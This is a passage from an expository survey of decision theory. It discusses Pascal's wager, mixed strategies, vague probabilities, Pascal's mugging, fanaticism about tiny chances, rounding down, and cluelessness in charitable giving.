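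This also avoids the dilemma, at least formally. Since salvation has no value of its own, there is no number to add one to. Someone could imagine a reward infinitely better than salvation, but Bartha's theory is consistent with there being none. However, the theory takes as "the starting point" the preference for any chance of salvation over any worldly good, which Pascal's argument was supposed to establish. Bartha acknowledges that the theory rationalizes Pascal's preferences instead of persuading people who don't share them. An opponent who would not give up a comfortable life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven can deny having such preferences.

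Jackson and Rogers compare infinite rewards by how they grow over time. Suppose that salvation provides one unit of happiness a day. After T days in heaven, it contributes pT to the expected utility of wagering and pT/2 to that of the coin toss. The other payoffs are finite and matter less as T increases, so the ratio between the two options approaches 2 to 1, and wagering is better. On this account, a heaven with two units a day would be better than one with one, so salvation is not the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers regard that as a problem for Pascal's theology rather than for the argument. They are more confident that a 0.9 chance of heaven is better than a 0.1 chance than they are that nothing could be better than heaven, and it is hard to disagree. But their version also gives up Pascal's claim that the size of p doesn't matter. In their example, a man choosing among eight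 worldviews should become a Muslim, but this depends on the probabilities he gives to the other seven.

### Continuing to deliberate

Hájek and Jackson also report a later argument by Hájek (2024) about a person who is still deciding whether to wager. If this person gives some positive probability to deciding in favor of wagering, then deliberating already has infinite expected utility. Wagering is no improvement, so they may as well go on deliberating. This justifies postponing the decision, but not resolving never to make it. Someone certain to deliberate until death, and to do nothing else that might lead to wagering, would have only finite expected utility.

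Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. The expected utility of deliberation would then be undefined. Hájek rejects this view, but argues that it would not help Pascal anyway, because infinity is not greater than an undefined quantity. Wagering would therefore not have the highest expected utility, and the third premise would not require it.

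### Combining the two objections

Appealing to regularity to answer the vague-probability objection makes the mixed-strategy objection harder to answer. Regularity requires rational people to give every contingent proposition a positive probability, so it keeps zero out of the range for God's existence if God's existence is contingent. But whether a person will someday wager for God is plainly contingent, so they must also give that a positive probability, whatever they do now. Any action, such as going for a beer, then has infinite expected utility for every rational person.

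Neiva considers mixed strategies for a person whose range excludes zero, such as [0.01, 0.1]. The coin toss has infinite expected utility at every point in this range, just as wagering does, and all five of Neiva's rules permit it. He also claims that Schlesinger's rule cannot break the tie when the probability is vague. He says that comparing the chances of salvation would require choosing the top, the bottom or the midpoint of the range, and that there is no principled way to choose.

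That claim seems to be mistaken. The chance of salvation is p for someone who wagers and p/2 for someone who tosses the coin. Since p/2 is smaller than p at every positive point in the range, the person doesn't have to choose a point. Neiva uses this method himself when he shows that surreal numbers make wagering better than any mixed strategy at every point. His other worry is that the chance of ending up wagering may itself be vague. For example, going for a beer might lead to wagering with a chance somewhere between 0.001 and 0.2. But wagering outright still gives a better chance of salvation, as long as the upper figure is below 1. This vagueness is a problem only when comparing two such actions, like going for a beer and going for a walk.

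Interval dominance is an exception. With surreal numbers and the range [0.01, 0.1], it permits the coin toss because the highest value of the toss, about 0.05ω, exceeds the lowest value of wagering, about 0.01ω.

Neiva sets aside ranges that include zero before he turns to mixed strategies. The following calculation for those ranges is derived from the premises, not taken from a published result. For the skeptical agnostic in the running example, a lottery with chance q of having to wager is worth 5q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 5q, when p is zero, and infinity at every other value of p in the range.

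| Option | Value at p = 0 | Value at any positive p in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | 5 | ∞ |
| Toss a fair coin | 7.5 | ∞ |
| 1-in-100 lottery | 9.95 | ∞ |
| 1-in-a-million lottery | 9.999995 | ∞ |
| Do not wager | 10 | between 9 and 10 |

Reducing the chance of wagering raises the value at p = 0 and does not lower it at any other p. For every lottery there is therefore a better one with a smaller chance of wagering, so no lottery is best. But reducing the chance to zero makes the value at every positive p drop from infinity to less than 10.

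Maximality permits all of these options, since none is better than another at every point. A stricter rule would reject an option if some other option is never worse and sometimes better. It would reject wagering, because the coin toss is better at zero and equally good elsewhere. It would also reject the coin toss and every other lottery, because a lottery with a smaller chance of wagering is always available. That would leave only not wagering, even though it is worse than every rejected option at every point except zero. This seems a good reason not to use the stricter rule when every lottery can be improved on by another.

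The calculation depends on a religious life being less happy than a secular one if there is no God. If f1 is 12 instead of 5, a lottery is worth 10 + 2q when the probability of God is zero, so a larger chance of wagering is better. Outright wagering then beats every lottery at zero and ties with them at positive probabilities. In this case, including zero in the range would help Pascal, because it would break the tie that remains when the probability is exact and positive.

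If f1 is 5 again and salvation is worth the surreal number ω instead of ∞, a larger chance of wagering is better at every positive probability in the range and worse at zero. No option is at least as good as another throughout the range, so even the stricter rule permits the skeptical agnostic to wager, toss a coin or not wager. Using surreal numbers overcomes the mixed-strategy objection for a person with an exact positive probability, but it does not weaken the vague-probability objection.

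## Vague probability and fanaticism about tiny chances

Making the value of salvation finite but very large also overcomes the mixed-strategy objection. But Pascal's reasoning then applies to any large enough promise, whoever makes it. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, illustrates this with a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay many times its value the next day. Pascal answers that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. So the mugger asks how likely it is that he has magical powers and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ extra happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. By then he doubts that infinite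 values make sense, but this doesn't affect the mugger's offer, because the mugger says his powers are "strictly finite".

Fanaticism is the view that any non-zero chance of a finite good is better than a guaranteed modest good if the finite good is large enough. Hájek and Jackson give a moral example in which one donation is certain to save 1,000 people from malaria and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. According to fanaticism, the second donation is better if the catastrophe would kill enough people. A billion might be enough, since the second donation would then save 100,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must accept fanaticism.

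### Why the question is unsettled

Most people find fanaticism absurd, but rejecting it also has consequences that are hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

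Someone who thinks every swap is an improvement, and that a series of improvements leads to something better, has to accept fanaticism. One way to avoid this is to say that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this tends to require an implausibly extreme aversion to risk. The other is to accept intransitive preferences, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

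Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that fanaticism is the least bad of these views. One of his arguments is that people who reject it may need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt before they can choose between two charities today. For example, if extra happiness matters less the more of it the world has already contained, the value of a gamble depends on the total so far, including the happiness of people nobody can now affect.

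In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) suggests a compromise: rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite ones, so a person may rationally have no settled preference between the modest good and the tiny chance. Hájek's skeptical agnostic also has no settled preference, but only because the probability is vague. Tarsney's compromise applies even when the probabilities are known.

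### The calculation with a finite prize

Let c be the cost of paying the mugger, V the prize, and [l, u] the payer's range for the probability of receiving it. Refusing is worth 0. For each probability p in this range, paying is worth pV − c, so its value lies between lV − c and uV − c.

If l is zero, paying is worth −c at the bottom of the range, however large the prize. Maximality therefore never requires paying, though it permits paying once V is at least c/u. If l is positive, paying is better throughout the range once V exceeds c/l, so maximality then requires it. The table gives examples for a wallet worth one happy day.

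| Range | Prize in days | Value of paying | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 10⁻¹⁶] | 10¹⁵ | −1 to −0.9 | Must refuse |
| [0, 10⁻¹⁶] | 10¹⁸ | −1 to 99 | May do either |
| [0, 10⁻¹⁶] | 10³⁰ | −1 to about 10¹⁴ | May do either |
| [10⁻²⁰, 10⁻¹⁶] | 10¹⁸ | −0.99 to 99 | May do either |
| [10⁻²⁰, 10⁻¹⁶] | 10²¹ | 9 to 99,999 | Must pay |

If the probability is vague over the range [10⁻²⁰, 10⁻¹⁶], the mugger has to promise more than 10²⁰ days instead of more than 10¹⁶. This makes his job only a little harder, because he can promise as many days as he likes.

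In one respect, Hájek's objection is stronger against the mugger than against the original wager. With an infinite reward, it fails if the range of probabilities excludes zero. With a finite prize, as with the $1 ticket, the range only has to come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the range contains every number above 0 up to 10⁻¹⁶. If the mugger offers 10³⁰ days, the range includes 10⁻³¹, where paying is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. If he offers more, a smaller number in the range gives the same result. Excluding zero, as regularity requires, therefore does not help the mugger.

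*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal offers the mugger a range of probabilities whose low end is "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger objects that everything possible should have a non-zero probability, and asks for a non-zero lower bound. But the objection doesn't justify the request, because every number in a range can be positive even if no positive number is a lower bound for all of them. Under maximality, Pascal could have kept his wallet at that point.

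Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution. Paying this mugger might bring a vast reward, but so might refusing, since some other being might reward people who keep their wallets. They argue that such possibilities can be ignored if they are symmetrical. Vague probabilities need not cancel, but they can still allow Pascal to refuse. Suppose that the probability of a reward for paying and the probability of an equal reward for refusing both range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, and can vary independently. For a prize of 10²¹ days, paying then has a net value of between −99,991 and 99,989 days. Raising the prize widens this range in both directions, so maximality never requires paying, even though both probabilities have a positive lower bound.

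### Known chances

None of this refutes fanaticism, which is a view about how to rank gambles whose probabilities are given. Someone with the range [0, 10⁻¹⁶] doesn't know whether they face a gamble with a tiny chance of winning or one with no chance. A fanatic can agree that such a person may refuse to pay, because fanaticism doesn't imply that anyone should pay for a gamble that cannot be won. If Pascal knew the chance was exactly 10⁻¹⁶, as he might with a well-tested lottery machine, there would be no range and the expected gain would again be 100 days.

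The St. Petersburg game is the standard example with known chances. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, although the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. A player who values every dollar equally should pay any finite price to play. The player cannot appeal to vagueness to justify refusing, because even the chance that the first heads comes on the hundredth toss is exactly 1/2¹⁰⁰.

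Outside thought experiments, tiny chances are rarely so precise. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that no casino could prove it was able to pay unlimited winnings. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a report by the research organization Rethink Priorities, observes that most realistic cases depend on uncertainty about how the world works. One of its examples is donating only to technology that could create trillions of digital minds. Vague probability is therefore more useful against fanaticism in practice than in theory.

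Even in practice, though, maximality permits refusing the mugger but doesn't require it. Hájek and Jackson note that any stranger in a crowd might have the mugger's powers, so someone who maximizes expected utility might have to give away wallet after wallet. With the range [0, 10⁻¹⁶], maximality permits this too, though most opponents of fanaticism would call it foolish rather than optional.

### Rounding down to zero

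A more forceful response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize, as Monton (2019) recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, which puts his threshold between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹, or between about one in a quadrillion and one in two quadrillion. Pascal's probability of one in ten quadrillion is below that, so paying the mugger is worth −1 and Pascal must refuse. Rounding down also works when the chances are known.

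The obvious objection is that any such threshold is arbitrary. Another is that rounding down throws away useful information. Suppose someone can choose between two free missile launchers to use against an asteroid, one with a 1-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with a 1-in-2-billion chance. If both chances count as zero, there is no reason to choose the better launcher. Someone with vague probabilities can keep this information. If the first launcher's chance of success is twice the second's on every precisification, the first is better whenever the chances are positive and no worse when they are zero.

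Monton also gives a reason for rounding down that is closer to Hájek's. He calls our tiny probabilities "amorphous", because nobody can assign well-considered exact numbers to the immense space of remote possibilities. Suppose a mugger offers $1 billion for a wallet containing $1, and the owner thinks the chance of being paid is one in a billion. A second mugger might offer $2 billion to someone who turns down the first. The decision about the first offer then depends on whether the probability of the second is above or below about one in two billion, and no one can judge that.

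Rethink Priorities develops this into a defence of rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, based on the limited resolution of evidence. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Similarly, a person who cannot tell a one-in-a-billion chance from no chance at all, given their evidence, may treat the two alike. The threshold for rounding down is then less arbitrary, because the evidence determines it. However, a person who cannot tell one in a billion from zero probably cannot tell it from two in a billion either, so the limits of their evidence give no reason to round down rather than up.

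Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), offers a way to make that choice. On her view, choosing with a vague probability is like choosing in a moral dilemma, and the norms for both are permissive. A person acts on one of the probabilities in their range and has considerable freedom about which. Someone whose range includes zero may therefore act as if the mugger has no chance of paying, much as a physicist may assume a frictionless plane without believing in one. With two options, this permits the same choices as maximality, but it also allows a person to have practical reasons for acting on one probability rather than another.

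Vague probabilities may leave people too free to ignore dangers. Rethink Priorities points out that deterministic theories give probability zero to a great many possible events. If a person always takes some such theory seriously, their range of probabilities will often include zero, and they will often be free to ignore a danger.

### The asteroid

Rethink Priorities tests rounding down on a case from the philosophers Richard Chappell and Petra Kosonen. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each build a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. If everyone builds one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But if everyone rounds chances below one in 100 million down to zero, nobody builds a missile and everyone dies.

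If a missile costs 1 unit and has a known one-in-a-billion chance of saving the Earth, which is worth ten billion units, building it has an expected gain of 10 − 1 = 9. Because the chance is known, vague probability can't justify refusing to build it. Maximality requires building it, and rounding the chance down to zero wrongly implies that it isn't worth building.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that each missile's chance of success is somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Building one is then worth between −1 and about 10, so maximality permits refusing, just as it permits refusing the mugger. A billion missiles would have about a 67% chance of saving the Earth at the top of the range but no chance at the bottom, so maximality permits even humanity as a whole to do nothing. Rethink Priorities says this kind of case casts the most doubt on rounding down, and it counts just as much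 against Hájek's reasoning.

Its answer uses Moss's view. People have strong practical reasons to act on a higher probability in the range, because underestimating the missile's chances could mean losing the Earth, while overestimating them would only waste the price of a missile. But the same is true of the mugger. Pascal could lose 10¹⁸ happy days if he underestimates the mugger's chances, and would lose a wallet if he overestimates them.

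Rethink Priorities adds that rounding down is more acceptable when there are tiny chances on both sides. For example, someone might reward Pascal for refusing. But a terrorist might also steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid toward Earth, so this doesn't clearly separate the two cases either.

A better way to distinguish them is to ask whether evidence supports a positive lower bound on the probability. Engineers who have tested similar missiles might be able to say that the chance of success is at least one in five billion. With the same cost and benefit as before, building a missile is then worth at least 2 − 1 = 1, and maximality requires it. No comparable evidence supports a positive lower bound on the probability that the mugger has magical powers. This explains why a person may ignore the mugger but not a danger that experts understand fairly well. It is less reassuring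 about new dangers, for which there may be no such evidence.

### Cluelessness

The problem becomes much larger if most decisions have effects that are this hard to assess. Wilkinson imagines a $2,000 donation for malaria bed nets that is certain to save one life. The donation will also have indirect effects, for example on population growth and politics, which may last for centuries. Suppose their expected value is vague, between −1,000 and 1,000 lives. The donation is then worth between −999 and 1,001 lives, so maximality permits either donating or keeping the money. Both would still be permitted if the donation saved ten lives instead of one. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness.

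DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends vague probabilities and accepts much of this result. If a person's beliefs are vague enough, maximality permits a very wide variety of actions under impartial consequentialism, the view that one should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, however distant. DiGiovanni grants that this is counterintuitive, but suggests that the problem may be the enormous scope of impartial consequentialism. People who also care about honesty, or about their own families, still have reasons to choose one action over another. This defence is reasonable, but it offers little help to donors who want to know which charity does the most good overall.

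The debate continued in June 2026, when Tremlett and Aldred, in *Announcing*, invited essays replying to a series by DiGiovanni on how impartial altruists should act when they are unaware of many possible consequences. They offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique.

One reply is that the ranges should be narrower. Forecasters often do well with exact probabilities, so people may know more about distant effects than they think. DiGiovanni answers that the record of exact forecasts in fields such as geopolitics does not settle how precise our probabilities should be, and that it is an even weaker guide in unfamiliar fields. Another reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, as in Hiller and Hasan's treatment of the mugger. This works if the probabilities are exactly equal, but not if each is vague and can vary independently.

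One could also keep the wide ranges and replace maximality. A rule that uses the midpoint of each range would recommend the bed nets, since the midpoint of −999 and 1,001 is 1. But under the same rule, Pascal should pay the mugger. The midpoint of his probability range [0, 10⁻¹⁶] is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so accepting the offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth 50 − 1 = 49.

A more cautious rule might ignore the most extreme 1% at each end of a range, so that a few outlying probabilities could not block a comparison. The indirect effects of the bed nets would still range from −980 to 980 lives, so the rule would not help the donor. Pascal's range would shrink to 10⁻¹⁸ to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, so he would have to pay for any prize above 10¹⁸ days. The skeptical agnostic's range of [0, 0.1] would no longer include zero, so the agnostic would have to wager for God.
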